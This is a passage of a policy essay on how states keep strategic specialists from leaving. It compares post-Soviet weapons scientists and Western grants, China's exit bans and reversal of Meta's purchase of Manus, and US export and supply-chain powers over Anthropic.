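| Ball and Gerber | All scientists surveyed | Consider working in one of the four states | 21% |
| Ball and Gerber | Scientists with Western grants | Consider working in one of the four states | 12% |
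| Ball and Gerber | Scientists without Western grants | Consider working in one of the four states | 25% |

Ball and Gerber's survey was not limited to weapons scientists, and it excluded the main nuclear weapons laboratories because the Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes. Respondents who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing to go than the others, which is some reason to think scientists at the excluded institutes would have answered similarly. But nuclear weapons designers lived in closed cities under closer supervision, and might have differed in ways the survey could not detect.

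Half of the scientists in the survey had received Western grants. They were about half as willing as the rest to consider working in the four states, and Ball concluded that "the programs work". The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the grants were not assigned at random. Scientists who already had Western colleagues, or who disliked the idea of working for Iran, may have been more likely to apply for the grants and get them. Some may also have told the researchers what they thought a Western funder wanted to hear. The US State Department paid for the survey through its ISTC programme, which gave it an interest in a favourable result.

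*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a conference paper on the survey, reports a comparison that supports Ball and Gerber. Russian grants did not show the same pattern as Western grants, as they should have if grants simply went to better scientists and better scientists were less willing to leave. This makes it less likely that talent or professional success explains the whole difference, though Western grants may still have attracted people who were already friendlier to the West.

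Neither survey can predict how many people would leave. Some scientists who said they would consider a job in Iran might turn down a real offer once they had to tell their families and risk arrest, while anyone already selling secrets had every reason to answer no. The wording of the question also matters a great deal. Only 14 per cent of Tikhonov's nuclear experts said they would like to work outside Russia at all, while 21 per cent of the scientists in the later survey said they would consider four particularly unattractive destinations. The surveys also questioned different groups of people, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

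The surveys are more useful for comparing groups. Ball and Gerber found less willingness among women, older scientists and people in or near Moscow. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later paper on the same 602 scientists, reports that younger scientists were less likely to accept a responsibility to society for their work. A programme to prevent departures would therefore have had reason to concentrate on younger scientists away from Moscow. Some American projects instead favoured older scientists, because they counted people as weapons experts only if they were old enough to have worked at a weapons institute in Soviet times.

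### Criticism of the grants

Weiner mainly criticises the American programmes for not knowing whom they were paying. Russia would not supply a list of its weapons scientists, so some programmes asked applicants to fill in a short checklist of their skills and made little effort to verify the answers. Institute managers had a motive to exaggerate, because they knew that projects with more weapons experts were more likely to be approved. She estimates that at least half of the programmes' resources went to people with no skills relevant to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government that paid AI researchers to stay in the country would also have to decide which researchers qualified.

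Many of the real weapons experts would have stayed anyway. In Ball and Gerber's survey, three-quarters of the scientists without Western grants were unwilling to consider working in the four states. Each departure prevented therefore cost far more than each grant. The grants may still have been worthwhile, because a government could not tell in advance which scientists might leave, and a single well-placed specialist can do a great deal of damage, as A. Q. Khan did.

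A more serious objection is that the money kept Russian weapons institutes alive. A critic quoted by the Lincoln Daily News (2011) said this support had probably undone whatever good the ISTC did by diverting people from weapons work. Another commentator, Ryan, replied that Russia's military institutes were little threat to the United States compared with the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea. Van der Meer, who ran the centre, credited it with creating a civilian research community in Russia almost from nothing.

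The critic was probably right that the grants helped some institutes survive, because they paid for equipment and overheads as well as wages. But 61 per cent of the scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey said that Western grants and contracts had encouraged more non-military work. A laboratory could do more civilian research and still keep together a team that knew how to make weapons. Whether this was worthwhile for the donors depended on how much they feared Russia itself. In 2011, Ryan still described the two countries as "not on the verge of war".

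### How many left

There is no reliable count of the Soviet weapons specialists who went to work for states such as Iran and North Korea. Figures for scientific emigration in general are little help, partly because they conflict. Zinberg cites a Russian ministry's estimate that 90,000 scientists left in 1991 alone. The National Research Council reports that slightly over 2,000 people a year emigrated from the whole science sector between 1990 and 1993. The smaller figure is more credible because it comes from a Russian statistical centre that examined the larger numbers and could not find their source. However, the smaller figure may leave out scientists who went abroad on temporary contracts.

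Most emigrants went to Israel, Germany or the United States. But as Zinberg points out, five people going to work for Iran or Libya would pose the same risk whether 100 people emigrated or 100,000. A Pentagon adviser estimated that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had left for the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but nobody knew how many had gone to states that wanted biological weapons.

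The available evidence suggests that foreign recruiters hired few Soviet weapons scientists. Schweitzer (2000), in *Redirection and Erosion of Russian Brainpower*, wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen in Russian cities. He had run the ISTC and might have wanted to believe this. Tikhonov had good reason to stress the danger, but Tikhonov's report also mentions no confirmed case beyond the group from Miass. Successful recruits would have tried to stay hidden, so the true number is almost certainly higher than the known cases.

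The ISTC cannot have been the main reason so few left at first, because it opened only in 1994, after the specialists had lived through two years of collapsing pay. Russian surveillance probably helped keep them in the country. In 1993 a Russian official said the authorities were watching 3,500 nuclear physicists, though Zinberg later put the number at only several hundred. Many scientists also had families, felt loyal to Russia or could earn more in a Moscow business than in a laboratory. ISTC grants may have mattered more as the hardship continued through the 1990s and others began to look for work abroad.

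Knowledge could also leave Russia without any Russian emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a growing practice of "brain drain through training", in which foreign students learned about weapons technologies at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. Carrigan had described the same transfer of knowledge through training in earlier nuclear programmes.

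## Manus and China's controls on AI specialists who leave

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, such as research, with little human direction. The company that makes it began in China, moved to Singapore in mid-2025 and sold itself to the American company Meta that December for about $2 billion. China then barred two of the founders from leaving the country and ordered the parties to undo the sale, which they had done by September 2026.

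In the Manus case, China was the home state and Singapore the host state. China acted against people who had already moved, whereas Russian police in 1992 stopped missile engineers at an airport before they could leave. Manus is the first clear case of a home state reversing an AI team's move, though China reversed only the sale to a foreign owner, and Manus still has its overseas headquarters in Singapore.

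### From Beijing to Singapore and Meta

The company started in 2022 as Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology. Xiao Hong is its chief executive and Ji Yichao its chief scientist. It released the Manus agent in March 2025, and within months the agent's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*.

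Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, invested in Manus in 2025. Some members of the US Congress questioned the deal and the US Treasury investigated it, according to *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026), an article in Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. In July 2025 the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* argued that Singapore offered more neutral ground and would make Manus more attractive to investors.

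The team left to reach foreign money and customers. Nobody had ordered it to stop its work, so its reasons were closer to OTRAG's than to those of a team fleeing a halt order.

On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Meta did not publish the price, which most reports put at about $2 billion. A source told Reuters that the deal valued Manus at $2 billion to $3 billion.

### The exit bans and the cancellation order

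On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it would assess whether the sale complied with Chinese law on export controls, trade in technology and overseas investment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*.

In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and Ji from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. The Financial Times, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. They could travel inside the country and faced no charges.

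Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The report is very probably right, because Lianhe Zaobao's own sources later described the lifting of the restrictions. The ban may also have covered more people, since a later Financial Times report, relayed by Hoje Macau's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), refers to Xiao and other managers, including Ji.

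On 27 April the NDRC announced that the office in charge of security reviews had prohibited foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. The full announcement, in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is one sentence long and does not mention Meta. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes the decision as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under review rules that took effect in 2021.

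The sale had closed four months earlier. Manus's investors had been paid, and some of its staff were reportedly already working for Meta. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a note by the American law firm O'Melveny, compared undoing the sale to unscrambling eggs.

The commerce ministry first asked about technology exports, but the final order was based on foreign investment rules. China therefore did not have to show that the team had broken the law by moving to Singapore. It treated Manus as a Chinese business that a foreigner was buying, regardless of where the company was registered.

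### Why the move abroad did not protect the sale

On paper, the deal took place outside China. The buyer was incorporated in Delaware, and the company publicly selling Manus was registered in Singapore, according to a legal analysis published by Chambers. China could still enforce its order because it had power over people and businesses the parties could not do without.

Manus's founders lived in Singapore, but they went to Beijing when officials summoned them. The Chinese government could then keep them from their headquarters and their new employer for as long as it liked.

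The exit bans probably mattered a great deal because the formal penalties were weak. The law firm Withers says the review rules set no specific penalty for failing to report an investment, and reviewers can at most order the parties to restore the business to its earlier state. According to FrenchWeb's *La Chine interdit de sortie de territoire les fondateurs de MANUS*, any breaches would mostly concern reporting duties, which seldom bring heavy sanctions. Meta might have been willing to fight such an order in court or ignore it, but it would have found it much harder to run Manus with its chief executive and chief scientist unable to leave China.

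Manus also still had companies in China. FrenchWeb and The Straits Times both report that related companies remained registered in Beijing, and FrenchWeb also names Wuhan. These companies gave officials a legal connection to the business and something to investigate. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, an article in an American AI newsletter, is therefore at best partly right in describing Manus as having closed its business in China.

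China was able to undo the sale without destroying Manus because the company's early investors and managers bought it back from Meta at roughly the price Meta had paid. The investors included the Chinese technology group Tencent and two investment firms, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China). All three had large interests in China and good reason to cooperate with its government. The investors had already made their profit on Manus, but they raised money again for the purchase.

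Meta also had a commercial reason to comply, because Chinese companies advertise on its platforms even though the platforms are blocked in China. Techgoondu (2026), a Singaporean technology site, guessed that threats of penalties had influenced Meta. China used all these forms of pressure within a few months, so it is hard to tell which of them was decisive.

A later case suggests that China can block the sale of a foreign business that operates partly in China, without any exit ban. By December 2026 China had blocked the Japanese company SoftBank from buying the robotics division of ABB, a Swiss company, for $5.4 billion. Part of the division operates in China, and the companies were considering leaving that part out of the sale, Lianhe Zaobao reported.

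West Germany had much less power over its rocket engineers in Egypt than China had over the Manus team. The engineers worked for the Egyptian state, while the Manus team worked for a private company that needed its founders to travel and its investors to stay on good terms with Beijing.

### Separation, new money and the founders' travel

On 11 August 2026 Manus announced that it would soon be independent again. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* quotes its explanation that it had to "comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". Manus also had to delete data that some users had generated since the sale. It became independent on 1 September and released a new version of its agent on 28 September.

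Regulators had told Manus that its business would be unaffected once it separated from Meta, according to a Financial Times report cited in Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. On 8 October the company announced more than $500 million in new funding, led by IDG Capital and the Chinese private equity firm Boyu Capital. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reports that the round valued the company at $4 billion.

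The company was therefore worth about $3.5 billion without the new money. The investors who had bought it back at about $2 billion a few months earlier had gained around 75 per cent on paper. Their gain from obeying the Chinese government may make the next group of investors more willing to obey.

Both founders can apparently travel again. In October people familiar with the matter told Lianhe Zaobao that China had lifted the restrictions on Xiao and Ji, and the newspaper repeated this in December. The unnamed sources are the only evidence for Ji, but Xiao was also in Singapore for the September release and had recently travelled between the two countries.

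In December Manus had just over a hundred employees in Singapore and was still operating in Japan and San Francisco. But it was growing in China. All 17 jobs it advertised with its October funding were in Beijing, and it was preparing a product for Chinese users. World Journal's *拓中市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司* reported that Xiao had set up a new AI software company in Beijing, which he owned outright.

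A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that regulators had achieved their aim of stopping the sale, and that Chinese capital now dominated the company's ownership. China let the team continue its work and keep its foreign office, so the founders had little reason to resist once the sale had been stopped. A government that had imposed a halt order could not make the same offer, because it would want to stop the work itself.

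### Order No. 841

While the parties were separating Manus from Meta, China published new rules on who may leave the country. The rules, State Council Order No. 841, have 19 articles and took effect on 15 September 2026. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text of the main articles with an English translation.

Article 4 lists three grounds for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving:

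- After administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally, a ban of six months to three years.
- After unlawful activities abroad that endangered national security and interests, a ban of six months to three years from the person's return.
- After a breach of export controls, rules on trade in technology or "other regulations" that may endanger industrial or technological security, a ban with no stated length.

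The relevant ground for AI specialists is the third. The commerce ministry and other central government departments can impose the ban, and border officials enforce it. Under Article 6, the authority must give the person its reasons in writing and explain how to challenge the decision, but it can withhold this notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. An engineer might therefore learn of a ban only at the airport. According to a legal alert in the National Law Review, the government had issued no detailed guidance on how it would apply the rule.

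Lawyers and trade specialists disagree about how far Article 4 reaches. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, connects the article with the Manus bans in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026). It reads the article as a clear legal basis for barring anyone who may threaten national security, even if they have not broken a specific export rule. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, argue that the technology ground requires both a breach and a danger to security. They add that the authorities may not stop someone from leaving solely because of their job or employer.

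The wording supports Song and Guan, but the difference may matter little in practice. As they point out, an older law, in force since 2013, already lets central government departments bar any citizen from leaving if the departure may endanger national security or interests. The citizen need not have broken any rule. China barred the Manus founders from leaving six months before Order No. 841 took effect, so it evidently did not need the new rule to do so.

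The new rule may be more useful combined with State Council Order No. 837 on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026) explains that the order's limits on technology exports cover transfers that a company makes by posting technical staff abroad or arranging cross-border training. The order also lets Chinese regulators review deals and reorganisations that take place entirely abroad if they might affect national security.

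A company that copied Manus's move to Singapore today could therefore break the rules just by transferring its engineers, if their technology needed an export licence. The breach could then help justify exit bans on the people responsible. Song and Guan advise companies to check the export rules before they relocate a core team or an employee joins a foreign competitor. The older American and German controls mostly concerned documents, equipment and conversations, but under Order No. 837 moving staff can itself count as an export.

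### Travel approvals for specialists and their families

Other Chinese controls are known only from news reports. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that China had begun restricting foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek earlier that year. China had for years limited travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. Nye and Sun (2026), in *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed-Door Strategy*, describe a wider change in which controls that once applied only to senior officials now reach private founders.

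After Order No. 841 took effect, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also need Beijing's approval even for short trips abroad (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, reprinted in The Business Times, 2026). Government departments had told several people about the requirement, but the sources did not know whether it applied to every restricted specialist's family. The industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

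The table separates the published rules from the reported practices.

| Control | Evidence | Who it covers | Reason for stopping travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit and entry law, Article 12(5) | Published law | Any Chinese citizen | Departure may endanger national security or interests |
| Order No. 841, Article 4, technology ground | Published rule | Any Chinese citizen | A breach that may endanger industrial or technological security |
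| Travel limits at private AI companies | Unnamed sources | Leading specialists | The importance of their work |
| Approval for relatives' travel | Unnamed sources | Families of some AI and chip executives | The importance of the specialist's work |

The reports are credible because the controls they describe extend a practice that China has long used for state employees, but the details are uncertain. It is also unclear what happens to someone who travels without approval. Song and Guan explain that a public official's failure to get an employer's permission is normally an internal matter, and that border officers can stop the official only if a competent authority has imposed a formal exit ban. If the same is true of private AI companies, a specialist could leave China without approval but might lose their job or be unable to leave again after returning.

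Extending the controls to families would make it harder for specialists to move abroad for good. An engineer allowed to attend a conference in California has a strong reason to come home if their spouse and children need permission to follow.

### Beijing's justification

The Chinese government says it supports companies that expand abroad. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported the government's position that cross-border investment and technology cooperation must follow legal procedures. Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked social media account, argued in a commentary that the Manus decision was not a ban on AI companies going abroad.

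China's immigration authority also denied that Order No. 841 restricts ordinary people, saying in the state newspaper Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) that the rules would not affect tourism, family visits, study or business. An unnamed professor at a Chinese police university told the newspaper that Article 4 applies only when someone has both broken a rule and created a possible danger to security. The article compared the rule with laws in Australia, which can cancel a passport if officials reasonably suspect that the holder would harm national security, and the United States, which can refuse one to a person whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to its security or foreign policy.

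The comparison has some force, because democracies also restrict travel by people they consider dangerous, and the United States held Qian Xuesen for five years under an order that cited no export offence. But the comparison supports only the published rule. The reported approval system covers people who have broken no rule, because they are good at their jobs, and the government has not publicly explained it. The system also conflicts with Song and Guan's assurance that a person's occupation is not enough for a ban, unless officials consider requiring approval different from a ban.

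Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, gave a simpler explanation of the Manus decision in NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026). He said Beijing wanted to signal that it would prevent leaks of talent, data and capital in areas such as AI. This fits the case better than an effort to punish lawbreaking, since no charges were reported and China let the founders travel again once the sale was over.

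### Whether the controls make people leave earlier

Critics argue that such controls could drive away the people they are meant to keep. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers might have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict. When Manus moved, KrASIA similarly argued that companies can relocate more easily early on than they can take apart an established business later.

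Some evidence suggests that the controls discouraged moves at first. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that other startups founded in China responded by dropping plans to move abroad for foreign investment or partnerships. But the critics could still be right. Founders who already have offices, staff and investors in China may stay because leaving has become too risky, while students who have none of these decide to start their careers elsewhere. The effect on students would take years to appear and would be hard to separate from other reasons researchers move.

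Some founders may also learn to move their companies out of China more completely. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI quoted by the news site Semafor, said that moving to Singapore was supposed to be a deliberate strategy for the whole business rather than "a last minute step". A company that started in Singapore, hired there and took no Chinese investment would give Beijing much less to act on.

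China could also find this method harder to use again. Xiao and Ji went to Beijing when the NDRC summoned them, and other founders now know what might happen if they do the same. Founders who plan to sell to an American company may stay abroad until the sale is complete, or bring their families out first. The reported rule on relatives could be an attempt to prevent this, although Bloomberg's sources did not give that reason.

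### Singapore as host

Singapore gave Manus a place to register, an office and access to foreign investors. Semafor reports that Chinese startups also value Singapore's fast visas and welcoming regulation. These are ordinary benefits for a foreign business, and none could protect the founders once they were in Beijing.

Meta, the investors and the founders carried out the Chinese order themselves, so no Singaporean court or ministry had to decide whether to enforce it. Singapore's general policy suggests that it would have been reluctant to help either side. In November 2026 its home affairs ministry commented on an unrelated investigation into a company called Megaspeed. It said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but expects companies there to take them into account, according to AsiaOne's *Alice Huang, tied to Nvidia CEO, was barred from re-entering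 Singapore* (2026).

Under that policy, Singapore would probably not send engineers home for breaking a Chinese export rule, but it would not shield their company from the consequences. This caution may have helped it keep and attract AI companies. Manus kept its office there, and Lianhe Zaobao noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral had all expanded into Singapore during the same period. A host that openly defied China might have kept the American owner but lost some of its appeal to companies that want to do business with both China and the United States.

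A more determined host could offer citizenship. According to Song and Guan, Chinese citizens who settle abroad and voluntarily take another nationality automatically lose their Chinese one. Article 4 of Order No. 841 would then no longer apply to them, and their new country could seek consular access if China detained them. Visiting China would still be risky. According to CISTEC, Chinese law also lets officials stop foreigners from leaving if they are criminal suspects or another law or regulation forbids their departure. Founders would therefore be safer staying away, but that would be difficult for anyone with parents, employees or customers in China.

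## Britain's offer to Anthropic and US powers to stop an AI company leaving

In the spring of 2026, British officials tried to persuade Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, to expand in London. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Britain did not offer the company refuge from American law, and Anthropic stayed in the United States. If it had moved, the United States would have been the home state and Britain the host.

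That June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to two of its models. The order shows how quickly the US government can act against an AI company, though it did not concern a company leaving the country.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a few days to agree, according to Financial Express' *‘Kicked Anthropic out of our building’* (2026). If it refused, he said, he would either compel it under the Defense Production Act, which lets the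 government direct private industry, or expel it from the defence supply chain.

Anthropic still refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

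On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation made under the narrower law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The judge held that the law did not cover a company enforcing the limits in its contract in good faith. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority ruled that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough, whatever the company's motives. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that this reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked.

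The ban on defence work therefore stayed in force, but the ruling did not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

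### What Britain proposed

The Financial Times reported in April that staff at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had drafted proposals for Anthropic. These ranged from a larger London office to a dual listing, in which the company would sell its shares on both the London and American stock exchanges. According to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, the prime minister's office supported the work. One person who knew about the plans called a dual listing "the dream". Officials planned to present the proposals to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when he visited Britain in late May.

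London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, had already written to Amodei. City AM describes the letter as an invitation to move to the city, but in the sentence it quotes, Khan promises only a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment" in which "this kind of AI can flourish".

A second listing or a larger branch would not have freed Anthropic from American orders, since it would have remained an American company headquartered in San Francisco. Britain also had commercial reasons to court it. British officials had concluded that Britain had no rival to the leading American developers, and the government had announced a £40 million state-backed AI laboratory the month before. OpenAI had already promised to make London its largest research centre outside the United States. Anthropic had about 200 employees in Britain, and the former prime minister Rishi Sunak was one of its senior advisers.

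It is unclear whether Amodei made the visit or whether the proposals led the London office to grow. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in New York on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Reports of the flotation mention no London listing.

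IBTimes UK's *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that British savers could apply to buy shares at the offer price through RetailBook, an investment platform, until 18 November. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Said To Plan UK Share Offering Via RetailBook* reported that Anthropic planned to use a British scheme that lets companies sell shares to the public without a full UK prospectus. SpaceX had used the same scheme in June. Other American companies could also raise money this way without listing in London, so it was hardly a special concession to Anthropic.

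The company also had less reason to leave than the Stuttgart rocket engineers who went to Cairo because they had little work at home. Its reported value rose from $380 billion in April to about $1.1 trillion at the offer price in November, so the Pentagon's ban had not cut it off from American investors.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against hacking. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within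 hours, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

Lutnick's letter required a licence to send either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying it. He wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

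The two sides disagreed about the danger. Anthropic said the government had described, only verbally, a narrow way round Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated something much more serious, close to a working cyber weapon. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The government did not publish its evidence at the time, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

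Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). In his letter that day, he reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed (quoted in Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). On 30 June he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

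Under the directive, British researchers in the larger London office that Britain wanted would have needed a licence to work with their employer's newest models. The letter also covered exports to every destination, so an American colleague there might have needed one too. A host that attracts only a branch of a company can lose much of the benefit if the home state restricts what the branch may use.

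### Was the directive lawful?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The department had often sent such letters to companies that sold chips or chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter also relied on a power over emerging technologies that a 2018 law gave the department and that it had apparently never used.

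Four House members questioned the legal basis in the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They asked whether officials had consulted other agencies and given the public notice that the 2018 law requires.

Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send prompts and receive answers without seeing the model's weights or code, and that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could reply that a rival might copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers, a method called distillation. The article argues that this reply is unconvincing because the rules already let companies give foreign employees finished software that an expert could reverse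 engineer with effort.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers model weights the best fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. Showing them to a foreign employee in California can count as an export to that person's home country. The directive's legal basis was therefore weakest for ordinary customers who used the models remotely. A company leaving the United States would need to take its weights with it, and the government would have a much stronger case for stopping that.

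### Woodruff's argument that companies cannot leave

Anders Woodruff argues against relocation in a 2026 article for Redwood Research. He says a company that moved abroad to escape the US government's power would have to take its chips, staff, money and technology with it. The president could block most of these transfers without asking Congress, whereas taking over the company would be legally much harder.

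An AI company that moved to Europe but kept using American data centres would still be within the US government's reach, because the government could have them cut off its access. One reader had suggested such a move in a reply, saying that AI companies often rent their computers.

Moving controlled chips out of the United States counts as an export even if the company still owns them, and the president can change the list of controlled goods. Smuggling would not supply enough chips, because smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time and a leading developer would need millions.

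Another reader objected that the Trump administration had allowed chip sales to China and the construction of data centres in the Middle East. Woodruff accepted this as weak evidence that the government might be more permissive than he thought. But he argued that chip sales earn money for American companies and that the government can stop them later, while a company that has left is difficult to bring back. This is a good reason to expect the government to respond differently to an open departure, but it is less persuasive about a slow one, in which a company places each new data centre abroad with the government's approval. A Biden administration rule required companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States, but the government later rescinded it.

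A reader also pointed out that where companies install new chips will soon matter more than where the old ones are, and that factories outside the United States make most of the new chips. Woodruff's article had already noted that chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them not to supply a company that had left.

Once the president declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A company moving to London would have to deal with foreign landlords, suppliers and banks, and any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have reason to refuse the company as a customer.

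The act does not let the president control "informational materials", a limit that Harvard Law Review discusses in relation to the June directive. A company that sued over the directive argued that this exemption protected Fable. If the courts agreed, the act would be a poor tool for stopping the transfer of model weights, but the president could still use it to block the payments, which might be enough.

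Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases by November, according to its accounts. Nearly all of this was for compute and infrastructure, and almost $70 billion was due within a year. Moving its headquarters would not cancel those commitments. Amazon and Google each held shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and both are American companies that would have to obey a US order. One reader thought American investment was the whole argument, citing venture capital of $340 billion in the United States in 2025 and $58 billion in Europe. Anthropic's share offering raised more than the European total.

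Woodruff thinks a company could not move secretly because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate. This is convincing for a whole company, and a listed company must also tell its shareholders about major changes. A copy of the weights would be much easier to smuggle out. Woodruff replies that smuggling would be illegal and that people would notice if a powerful model appeared abroad without a long training run, but noticing the copy would not get it back.

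In May 2025 the US government rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the export control list, which supports one reader's doubt that American law restricted their export at all. But the June directive showed that the Commerce Department was willing to restrict exports with a single letter when no rule covered them.

**Allied hosts.** Woodruff expects the United States to block a move even to an ally such as Britain. It has already threatened sanctions to make European companies comply with its policy on Iran. To limit the diplomatic damage, it could prosecute only the company's leaders and deny the company American cloud services. Some readers thought a company would have nowhere to go, because every country rich enough to host a leading developer depends on the United States, China or the European Union. Woodruff suggested that Saudi Arabia might be an exception if a company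 could find the money.

The June directive supports his view that the executive could act in time. West Germany spent years debating a law to recall its engineers from Egypt, but the Commerce Department needed only one letter. Anthropic complied the same evening, although it disagreed with the order and lawyers doubted its legal basis. Going to court would have been slow. Anthropic waited almost six months for its first final ruling against the Pentagon's designation, and a company trying to leave could lose its staff and investors in that time.

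The directive also lasted only 18 days. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists had asked the government to lift it, and both sides wanted a quick settlement. A company trying to leave would probably get less sympathy, because its American customers would be afraid of losing it.

### Employees who leave on their own

Woodruff admits that these measures probably would not stop individuals from leaving with their own money, but argues that what they remember would probably not be enough to compete with the companies they had left. A reader cited Mistral, a French developer founded and largely staffed by former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind. It hires from American laboratories and buys American chips, and the US government does not object. Woodruff agreed that staff could join foreign companies, but thought that a sudden mass departure would provoke a stronger reaction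 than "the trickle of people to Mistral".

This is a large exception to his argument. A host country that wanted the people more than the company could hire them one at a time, and the US government could do little to stop them with the powers he describes over chips and bank accounts. China avoided this problem with Manus by barring the company's founders from leaving the country.

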